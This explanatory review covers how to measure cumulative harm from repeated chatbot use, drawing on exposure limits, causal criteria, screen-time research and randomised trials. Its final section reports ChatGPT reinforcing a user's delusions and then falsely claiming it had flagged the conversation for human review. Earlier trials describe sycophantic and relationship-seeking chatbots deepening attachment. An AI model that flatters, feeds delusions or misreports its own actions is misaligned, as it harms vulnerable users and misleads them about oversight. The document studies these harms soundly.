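A threshold curve is flat up to a certain dose and then rises. If that dose is three hours, the cap prevents all the harm. Shortening everyone's use prevents only a quarter of it and takes 45 harmless hours away from light users.

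With a U-shaped curve, harm falls as use rises from none to moderate, then rises again. This would justify helping the heaviest users cut down while leaving moderate users alone, and a general reduction could make many people worse off. But non-use may not cause the harm on the left side of the U. Teenagers who never use social media may be unhappy because they have no friends to message, in which case giving them an account would not help much.

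A population's dose-response curve can also differ from the curve for each person in it. If everyone has a threshold but the thresholds vary widely, average harm rises gradually with dose and may look linear. A company could then wrongly conclude that the first hour of use harms everyone a little.

### Limits at work

Workplace safety law combines limits on single moments with limits on accumulated exposure. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016), many airborne chemicals have a maximum average concentration over an eight-hour shift. To calculate the average, an employer multiplies each concentration by the number of hours it lasted, adds the results and divides by eight. In the official example, the limit is 100 parts per million (ppm), and a worker spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50:

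(2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25 ppm

This shift is legal, although the worker spent two hours above 100 ppm. Some other chemicals have a ceiling that exposure must never exceed, and some have both kinds of limit. A ceiling resembles a per-response policy because an inspector can establish a breach from one measurement, whereas checking the average requires a record of the shift. The law uses both because some chemicals do damage in a short burst and others through prolonged exposure. Chatbot companies could combine rules in the same way.

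The regulations also require employers to reduce the chemical in the air wherever feasible, and allow them to rely on respirators only where it isn't. A similar principle for chatbots would require companies to change the product before asking users to limit their use.

A limit on average exposure makes sense only if a short, strong exposure does the same harm as a long, weak one with the same total. Under this assumption, known as Haber's rule, the effect depends on concentration multiplied by time, so doubling the concentration halves the time needed for the same effect. *Concentration-time relationships for the effects of inhaled trichloroethylene on signal detection behavior* explains that regulators rely on Haber's rule when they assess solvents by average lifetime exposure.

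The rule often fails. *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* reanalysed earlier animal experiments and found that deaths often followed cⁿt, where n is not 1, much better than ct. Four hours at 100 ppm and one hour at 400 ppm have the same product of concentration and time, and the same average over a shift. But if n is 2, c²t is 40,000 for the long exposure and 160,000 for the short one, so the short one is more dangerous.

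Some poisons depart from the rule in the opposite direction. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, a paper on insecticides, reports that the effect of certain carcinogens grows with the square of time or faster. Peto's model of smoking has the same form, with a power of four. The neonicotinoid paper attributes such effects to chemicals that bind irreversibly to their targets in the body, so the damage can't wear off between doses.

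*Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* describes a third variant, in which only the concentration above some minimum counts, and anything below it is harmless however long it lasts. This variant is the most favorable to per-response policies. If mild sympathy had no lasting influence, a ceiling on each reply would protect every user indefinitely, and nobody would need the history. The threshold model assumed instead that small influences add up. Chatbot research has not yet established which is true, and the answer may differ between dependence and false beliefs.

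### From association to cause

Even a perfect measure of dose would not show that chatbots cause harm. To decide whether an association is causal, researchers still use nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. The table applies them to the claim that chatbot use isolates people.

| Consideration | Question for chatbot research | Could researchers answer it? |
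|---|---|---|
| Strength | Are heavy users much more isolated than light users? | Yes, but isolated people may choose heavy use |
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | Yes, in time, though the chatbots will have changed between studies |
| Specificity | Does use go with isolation and little else? | Probably not, as isolation has many causes |
| Temporality | Did use increase before friendships declined? | Yes, by measuring both repeatedly |
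| Dose-response | Does more exposure go with more isolation? | Yes, once they have a unit of dose |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, but plausible mechanisms are easy to find |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what psychologists know about isolation? | Partly |
| Experiment | Does isolation decrease when exposure does? | Yes, in trials or when a product changes |
| Analogy | Have similar products had similar effects? | Only weakly, given the disputes over screen time |

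The decisive question in *The environment and disease* (Hill, 1965), which was not intended as a checklist, is whether changing the exposure changes how often the harm occurs. Experiments address this most directly, but a company could also help by introducing a feature in one country before another and letting researchers compare the two.

A dose-response relation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. Hill thought that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked greatly strengthened the case that smoking causes the disease. But in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) warn that such a relation can easily result from confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both exposure and outcome. If shyness makes people use chatbots more and see friends less, the heaviest users will be the most isolated even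 if chatbots have no effect.

Shimonovich and colleagues suggest replacing specificity with a test of outcomes that the exposure could not have affected. For example, researchers could check whether people who use chatbots heavily today had fewer friends in 2019, before these products existed. If they did, at least some of the association between chatbot use and having few friends must come from differences between the people.

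Temporality, Hill's question of whether the exposure or the disease came first, is particularly important for slow harms. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises this question about the most serious cases. It suggests that people with existing vulnerabilities may seek more intense conversations with chatbots, and that these conversations may then worsen a condition they did not create. It also argues that clinicians would probably be seeing far more cases if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people. This is a reasonable argument against a common effect, but a rare one could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

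### The precedent of screen time

Researchers have already tried to apply the idea of dose to screen use. Much of the early work assumed that screens harm teenagers by displacing better activities, so each additional hour does more harm. *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2017) tested this assumption against the idea that moderate use is harmless or even beneficial and only heavy use is a problem.

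In one study, 120,115 English 15-year-olds reported their hours of screen use and answered 14 questions about their mental well-being. For most activities, well-being rose with use up to a point and then fell. On weekdays the turning point was 1 hour 40 minutes for video games, 1 hour 57 minutes for smartphones, 3 hours 41 minutes for films and television, and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers. Most turning points were later at weekends. The decline beyond them was small and explained at most 1% of the variation in well-being. The association between well-being and regular sleep was about three times as strong.

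These turning points come from a survey taken at one time, so they are a weak basis for legal limits. They identify the amount of use at which average well-being was highest, which is not necessarily the amount at which a particular individual begins to suffer. The differences between activities are also a reason not to set a single limit for "screens", and presumably not to set one for chatbots either.

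Amy Orben and Przybylski examined how much such findings depend on researchers' choices. Large surveys contain so many questions that someone could analyse them in thousands of defensible ways and report only the most striking result. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis, Orben describes running all the defensible analyses on three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Technology use was negatively associated with well-being but explained at most 0.4% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Orben judged this too small to justify a change in policy.

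Self-reported hours of media use are also rarely accurate and correlate only moderately with device logs. Questionnaires about problematic use match the logs even less well. These errors can hide a real effect, or create a false one if unhappy people overestimate their use. Chatbot companies could avoid this problem for their own products by using their exact logs, but outside researchers usually have to rely on self-reports.

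Unhappiness may also lead people to use screens more. Studies that follow the same people over time can at least establish which came first. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti et al., 2026) followed Australian adolescents from age 12 to 18. Higher use was associated with small increases in the later risk of depressive symptoms and poor well-being, and the risks were largest in early adolescence. This is better evidence of an effect than a single survey, though some unmeasured difference could still explain part of the association.

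Other recent work disagrees about the shape of the curve. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) reports on a study of 100,991 Australian students that found a U-shape. Among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being that moderate users had, and for boys the ratio was 2.25. According to Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens*, moderate use meant up to 12.5 hours a week, and students who used no social media also fared worse. But *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing* found little support for the moderate-use hypothesis for any screen activity it examined.

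An odds ratio of 3 can be consistent with an association that explains 0.4% of the variation, because the odds ratio compares the heaviest users with moderate ones, while the 0.4% is measured across all users. A company that looked only at its average user could miss a substantial problem among the heaviest users.

Hours of use may also be the wrong measure of exposure. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) grouped young Americans by how their addictive use of phones, games and social media developed over several years. Addictive patterns were associated with worse mental health and more suicidal behaviour, while Columbia University reports that total screen time was associated with neither. This favours measuring the kind of use, though addictive use may be an early sign of distress rather than a separate cause.

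Li and colleagues take two further lessons from social media research. Content and preference can reinforce each other, since people choose posts that suit their interests and those posts influence their later choices. A chatbot's earlier replies may similarly influence what a user asks for, so the request isn't independent evidence of what the user wants. People also differ in how they respond. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents, worse in others, and little or no change in the rest. They therefore consider time online an incomplete measure of risk, and they doubt that limiting the length of conversations would address every way a chatbot might cause harm.

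### What would a dose of chatbot be?

Suppose the student and her flatmate each spend an hour a day with a chatbot. She talks about her day, and 15 of the 30 replies she receives mildly reassure her that she needn't see anyone. He practises Spanish with a companion character. Most of its 60 replies correct his grammar, but three tell him that it will be miserable until he returns. Suppose also that raters score each reply from 0 to 3 for how strongly it encourages the user to depend on the chatbot. Her 15 reassuring replies score 1 each, his three emotional ones score 3 each, and all the others score 0.

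| Daily dose | Student | Flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Replies | 30 | 60 |
| Share of replies that encourage dependence | 50% | 5% |
| Total intensity | 15 | 9 |
| Total of squared intensities | 15 | 27 |

Measuring exposure in minutes doesn't distinguish the two users, and counting replies makes him appear to be at greater risk because grammar corrections are short. Both measures are easy to collect without reading the conversations, so they would be useful for finding people who use a chatbot far more than they used to. They can't be used to identify which features of the chatbot to change.

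The share of replies with a particular feature separates the users but ignores quantity. Someone who received two replies a day, one of them reassuring, would have the same 50% share as the student. Total intensity accounts for both number and strength, but it follows Haber's rule in assuming that three mild replies have the same effect as one strong reply. If strong replies have a disproportionate effect, squaring the scores may be more accurate, and the flatmate then has the higher dose.

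A company's choice between the last two rows would determine which user it tried to protect. A per-response rule that blocked scores above 2 would remove all of the flatmate's dose and none of the student's. That rule would be good only if the squared scores, rather than the simple total, predicted harm.

Measuring content also introduces new errors. The two automated judges in the EUDAIMONIA tests disagreed widely about how many replies contained engagement hooks, so a dose measured in hooks would depend on which judge was used. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* offers another possible unit, a clinical risk score for each turn of a conversation, and proposes classifiers that detect when the risk begins to rise. But it warns that making a chatbot more empathetic to prevent open encouragement of harm could increase emotional dependence. A single score would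 hide this trade-off, because one component would fall as the other rose.

Workplace regulators handle mixtures by dividing the concentration of each chemical by its own limit and adding the fractions. In the official example, three chemicals at 500, 45 and 40 ppm have limits of 1,000, 200 and 200 ppm. The sum is 0.925, which is acceptable because it is below 1. A chatbot company could in principle add up a user's exposure to flattery, reassurance and expressions of longing in the same way. But the formula needs a limit for each component, and no study has established a safe daily limit for flattery.

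### Does it matter that chatbots adapt?

A critic might object that dose is the wrong concept, because a cigarette is much the same whoever smokes it, while a chatbot writes something different for every user and may use what they have told it before. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this could connect observing users and influencing them more tightly than on social media, though they don't claim that anyone has measured the difference. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument in response to the user's latest objection.

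Variety alone is a weak objection to using these methods. Cigarettes have changed too, and Peto mentions that trends in tar levels may have distorted estimates of the dose. The mixture formula exists because workers breathe different combinations of chemicals. People also vary in their sensitivity to drugs and fumes, but researchers can still estimate average effects and look for groups at higher risk.

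Feedback is a more serious difficulty, because the dose then depends on the effect of earlier doses. Return to the student whose accumulated influence levelled off at 10. Suppose that as she becomes more attached, she reveals more about what comforts her, and the chatbot's replies become more influential as a result. If each day's influence is 1 plus 5% of what has already accumulated, then

Sₜ = 0.9 Sₜ₋₁ + (1 + 0.05 Sₜ₋₁) = 0.95 Sₜ₋₁ + 1

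The accumulated influence now approaches 20 instead of 10 and passes the threshold on day 14. If the feedback is 10%, it cancels the decay, and the influence grows by 1 every day without limit. A dose that was safe with a fixed chatbot can therefore be unsafe with one that adapts, even when both start with the same replies.

Epidemiologists face a version of this problem in medicine. Doctors often raise a dose because the patient is getting worse, so a simple comparison makes the drug look harmful. One remedy gives more weight in the analysis to patients whose dose was unusual for their condition, since their illness is less likely to explain it. Kelly and colleagues note that researchers have combined this remedy with weighted cumulative exposure. The remedy works only if someone recorded the patient's condition at each stage. For the student, this would mean asking regularly about her friendships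 and mood.

Researchers can also treat the chatbot's way of responding as the exposure, which avoids having to define a dose. Li and colleagues suggest comparisons that vary one response policy or memory practice and keep the other features similar. Half the participants in a trial could use a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, and half could use the same model without memory. Any difference between the groups in how isolated participants are would include all the effects of memory, such as those from extra hours of use and more personal replies. Trials that measure or assign the amount of use address a different question, and participants can still use a chatbot more than the researchers asked. Comparing policies directly tests a feature the company controls, but the result applies to the version tested, which the company may replace before a year-long trial ends.

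## Controlled experiments on repeated chatbot use

Suppose researchers ask people to use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and some choose to use it for 20. If the people who use it longest end up loneliest, the extra use may have caused their loneliness or resulted from it. If the researchers instead randomly assign people to five or 20 minutes a day, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference in loneliness is probably an effect of the extra time. Trials of repeated chatbot use often report both kinds of comparison, sometimes in the same table, but only the randomised ones are good evidence of cause.

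### Time that participants chose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They did not randomise how long participants spent with the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 minute to almost 28.

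People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and has bad consequences. Fang and colleagues report coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. The regression tables give daily time in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's times spread around the average, not in minutes. Each coefficient is therefore the expected difference, in questionnaire points, between two people with the same starting score whose daily times are one standard deviation apart.

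| Outcome | Scale | Difference in final score | Difference across all weekly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.034 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.054 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.106 | +0.03 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.040 | +0.02 |

These differences are small. The loneliness score is the average of eight answers, so a difference of 0.034 is equivalent to about one person in four moving one answer by one step. Emotional dependence has five questions, and the difference there is equivalent to about one person in two moving one answer by one step.

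The final-score analysis also looks more precise than it is. Its table lists 981 observations, but the degrees of freedom imply 4,905, or five per participant. Counting everyone five times leaves the coefficients unchanged but makes the standard errors less than half their correct size. The associations with daily time would remain statistically significant after a correction, but most of the reported differences between the randomised conditions would not. None of those differences is statistically significant in the analysis of weekly scores. The trial is therefore weak evidence for its published finding that voice left people less lonely and less dependent than text.

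Adjusting for starting scores doesn't make the associations with time causal. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, she might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot for longer, and her starting score would predict neither change. One randomised comparison gives indirect evidence about the effect of time. Assigning people to the engaging voice instead of text increased their time with the chatbot (6.16 minutes a day against 4.35), but they were no more dependent at the end, and possibly less. This doesn't support the idea that minutes alone cause dependence, but it doesn't rule it out either, because voice differs from text in other ways that could have offset a harmful effect of the extra time.

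Every group in this trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbot use itself changed loneliness or socialising. Both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app among US students, students without the app also became less lonely as the semester went on. Loneliness fell faster among those with the app, but the researchers could establish this only because they had a comparison group.

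### A randomised dose of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to randomising dose in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied the intensity of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour rather than the minutes of use. This behaviour includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, disclosures about itself and signs of interest in the user.

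They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h is the model's normal list and v is the steering vector, the steered model continues with

h + λv

where the number λ sets the dose. To find v, the researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable. They then applied it at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trial used five doses, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and it is convenient to call the positive doses warm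 and the negative ones cold.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can easily override them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and the replies remained coherent. However, sycophancy scores also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so the trial can't separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of more agreement.

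The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the trial. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and each person's dose stayed the same throughout. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

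| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Change during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage of warm fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | Stable |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

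People found the chatbot most engaging and likeable, and became most attached to it, at about λ = 0.5 rather than at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme displays of emotion from a machine put people off. They also scored 100 existing models on relationship-seeking. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, and newer models tended to score higher, so ordinary products were moving towards the dose that produced the most attachment.

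An intuitive per-response rule that banned only the most effusive replies would remove the dose of 1 but leave the dose of 0.5, to which people became more attached. A rule based on the trial would set a lower ceiling, which a company could apply to each reply without storing anybody's history. This is good evidence that per-response proxies can work. But finding the right ceiling took a month-long trial, and ratings of single replies would have been misleading because warmth had its greatest advantage in the first session.

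Kirk and colleagues interpret the changes over time using a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. Liking, measured by how engaging participants found the chatbots, fell slightly with each session for the warm chatbots and rose slightly for the cold ones. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. This sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ. From the first weekly rating to the fourth, it rose about 3.7 points more at the warmest dose than at the coldest.

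This extra growth is the trial's most direct evidence that an effect accumulates, because it comes from comparing randomised groups over time. The evidence is not strong, since the result only just reached statistical significance. The overall rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect that loss rather than a need that grew each week.

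At the end, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in a separate study of 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Within the main trial, the warm and cold groups did not differ overall in how often they said goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

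For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of "dependency formation". They calculate that the pattern would occur in one additional person for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics, compared with a cold one that discussed policy, the figure was one in 11. "Dependency formation" is a stronger term than the measurement supports, because the classification depends only on whether each person's two trends went up or down. Somebody whose liking fell very slightly and whose sadness rose very slightly counts as a case.

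The trial found no benefit or harm to well-being from warmth. After a month, the warm and cold groups had the same average emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. For social health the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals make a large average effect within four weeks very unlikely. Warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation, but by less as the month went on.

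The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. This could mean that emotional conversations worsened emotional health or that policy conversations improved it. Only the policy group finished with better emotional health than people who had used the chatbot once, which favours the second explanation, but the comparison with one-time users was not randomised.

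Emotional dependence has appeared in a randomised trial only in a mild form. Chatbot warmth made people somewhat more attached and more interested in future AI companionship, with no measurable harm to their lives within a month.

### Does memory make the effects accumulate?

Two trials have now compared the same model with and without memory, as Li and colleagues recommended. This comparison helps test whether a chatbot's memory of its users makes it affect them more over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their well-being, although it made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend.

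The other trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), included 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no background information. In every group, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, became more willing to take its advice, and disclosed more about themselves. Closeness grew at about the same rate with or without the summaries, but disclosures increased faster in the group whose chatbot received them.

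Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but they had no group that used the chatbot less often, so they could not separate exposure from other changes over the five days, such as growing used to the questionnaires. One result suggests an effect outside the conversations. People with the memory-based chatbot or the one that knew nothing about them became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not show the same decline. The researchers speculate that a chatbot with a profile of the user feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for human advisers.

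A chatbot without memory can still have a cumulative effect, because the user remembers the earlier conversations. Turning memory off would not reliably prevent the student from becoming attached, and it would remove the information a history-dependent policy needs to detect her attachment.

A trial of sycophancy supports the same point. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Each person with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory between conversations. They were less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point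 scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

The sycophantic group's greater inclination to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early in the trial and then persisted. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Some harms that seem to build up over time may therefore begin almost at once, in which case a short test could find them. All the chatbots in the trial used the same underlying model, so a per-response rule could also address these harms by requiring the neutral style in every reply. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such a rule would be unpopular. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

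### Comparing use with non-use

Trials that compare two kinds of chatbot can't show whether using either is better than using none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a chatbot with word games instead. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing games such as Wordle. The games served as the control because they resembled chatting in most respects except that they weren't social. Both groups typed on a similar website or app, and neither simply had more free time than the other.

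The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought their activity had on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the players, but this difference was gone by day 21. Replika was less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, compared with 62% of the players.

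These results are evidence against a large effect on the average new user, but they don't rule out a small one. Only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group. A simple comparison of two groups that size will usually miss a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations, and most of the effects in the bigger trials are smaller than that.

Guingrich and Graziano think there is a psychological mechanism that the average doesn't show. People who began with a stronger desire for social connection tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness or the capacity to feel pain. Those who saw it as more human reported greater effects on their social lives, with a correlation of 0.52, and the effects they reported were mostly positive. In a statistical model, seeing Replika as more human accounted for 57% of the link between desire for connection and reported effects.

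However, the experiment did not randomise how human Replika seemed, so people who like the app may both describe it as human and credit it with improving their friendships. Scores on the separate social health scale showed no relation to seeing the chatbot as human, so the evidence for this mechanism comes from what participants believed about the app's effects. Participants who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported larger social effects from playing them.

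Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger trial for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and conversations about relationships or personal reflection were rare.

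Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Those participants also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their working time did not change significantly. Mood and general well-being did not differ significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers described participants turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that a harm that emerges over many interactions can come from good answers. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with a good recipe. The harm, if there is one, is that the user didn't call a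 parent, and no rule about the recipe's content could prevent that.

The trial has weaknesses that matter because the effect is so small. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from technology to help them. All had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depended heavily on it were probably less likely to take part. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If the one-day participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of the longer break would look too large. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

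The break benefited people more if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they had used AI for more minutes a day. This is what one would expect if the effect built up over months as people stopped asking each other for help, and it is another reason to doubt that daily minutes are the right measure of exposure. But early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, and the researchers could randomise only the break, not how long people had been using ChatGPT.

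### Tutors and later performance

Tests and grades make a chatbot's effect on skill easier to study than its effect on loneliness. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons. Their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most.

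At a US university, access to an AI tutor instead lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors. In the remaining trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), 18 middle schools in Tennessee used the teaching site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone, probably because students seldom used the tutor.

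The teacher's role might explain why the Sierra Leone trial went well. A teacher can make pupils attempt a problem before they ask for help and notice when they are copying. But the trials differ in the students' ages, the subjects, the tutors and what the students would have had instead, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A better test would randomise the tutor's policy among similar classes, with one version giving solutions on request and another asking for an attempt first. All students would then take an exam without access to AI.

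These trials also measure how much students learn, which is slightly different from whether they lose skills. A student whose grade is lower than it would have been has probably learned less, but she may still know more than when the course began. To show that she lost a skill, researchers would have to test her without the tutor before and after the course. The distinction may not matter much for students, since failing to learn a skill can be as harmful as losing one.

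The opposite results show that an answer being correct and well explained is weak evidence of how it affects learning. OpenAI's rule is to offer users a choice when a request conflicts with a skill they want to develop. This is a reasonable response, but none of these trials tested whether students given that choice would learn more.

### From weeks to years

How well a four-week trial measures the effect of years of chatbot use depends on how quickly the chatbot's influence fades. In the model of decaying influence, accumulated influence rises to a plateau under steady use. If 90% of it carries over from each day to the next, 28 days of use reach 95% of the plateau. If 99% carries over, they reach only a quarter. Trials that take the chatbot away have the same limitation. A 14-day break would remove 77% of the accumulated influence in the first case and 13% in the second. The small fall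 in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured could therefore be most of the effect of using AI or a small part of it.

Extending the trends from a short trial is also unreliable. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots' advantage in engagement shrank steadily, while attachment to them grew. If both trends continued in a straight line, the cold chatbots would be ahead in engagement after about 30 sessions, and attachment to the warm ones would grow without limit. Neither outcome is likely, and four weeks of data can't determine when the trends would change.

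Trials of this size also provide little evidence about rare harms. Even if none of 2,028 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. A much lower rate would still affect many people among hundreds of millions of users. Most participants in these trials spent between five and 20 minutes a day with a chatbot, far less than the heaviest users do. Researchers can't ethically assign anyone several hours a day with a product they suspect of causing dependence.

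Longer studies have not been randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with one another. More intense use at the first survey predicted more use for companionship at the second, but early use for companionship did not predict more intense use later, which suggests that heavy use can turn into companionship. However, only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and those who had stopped using the app or were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the strongest studies on whether companions replace human contact, a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, both lacked a comparison group without AI.

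A developer could run a longer experiment than any of these by asking users for consent, giving a random half of them a slightly less relationship-seeking chatbot for a year, and surveying both groups about their friendships every few months. Frequent model updates would not invalidate the comparison as long as both groups received them and one group's chatbot remained less relationship-seeking. Participants would not have to give up the chatbot or use it more than they wanted, and those who spent hours a day with it would be people who already did so before the trial.

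## Records of real use: chat logs, usage figures and individual cases

Some people spend most of the day with a chatbot, and their chat logs preserve every message. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT over roughly three weeks in May 2025, an average of about 14 hours a day.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Brooks as a small-business owner with no history of mental illness. With his permission, a former OpenAI safety researcher analysed his transcripts, which contain more than a million words, for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future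 self were evidence that he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

A reviewer could reject many of these replies without seeing the three weeks of history. Brooks's case therefore differs from that of the student, whose chatbot never wrote anything objectionable. Brooks's logs are mainly useful for finding out why nobody intervened when so many individual replies were bad.

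Brooks eventually recovered with the help of Google's Gemini, a chatbot that had taken no part in the conversation. He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. This was false, because ChatGPT can't request human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

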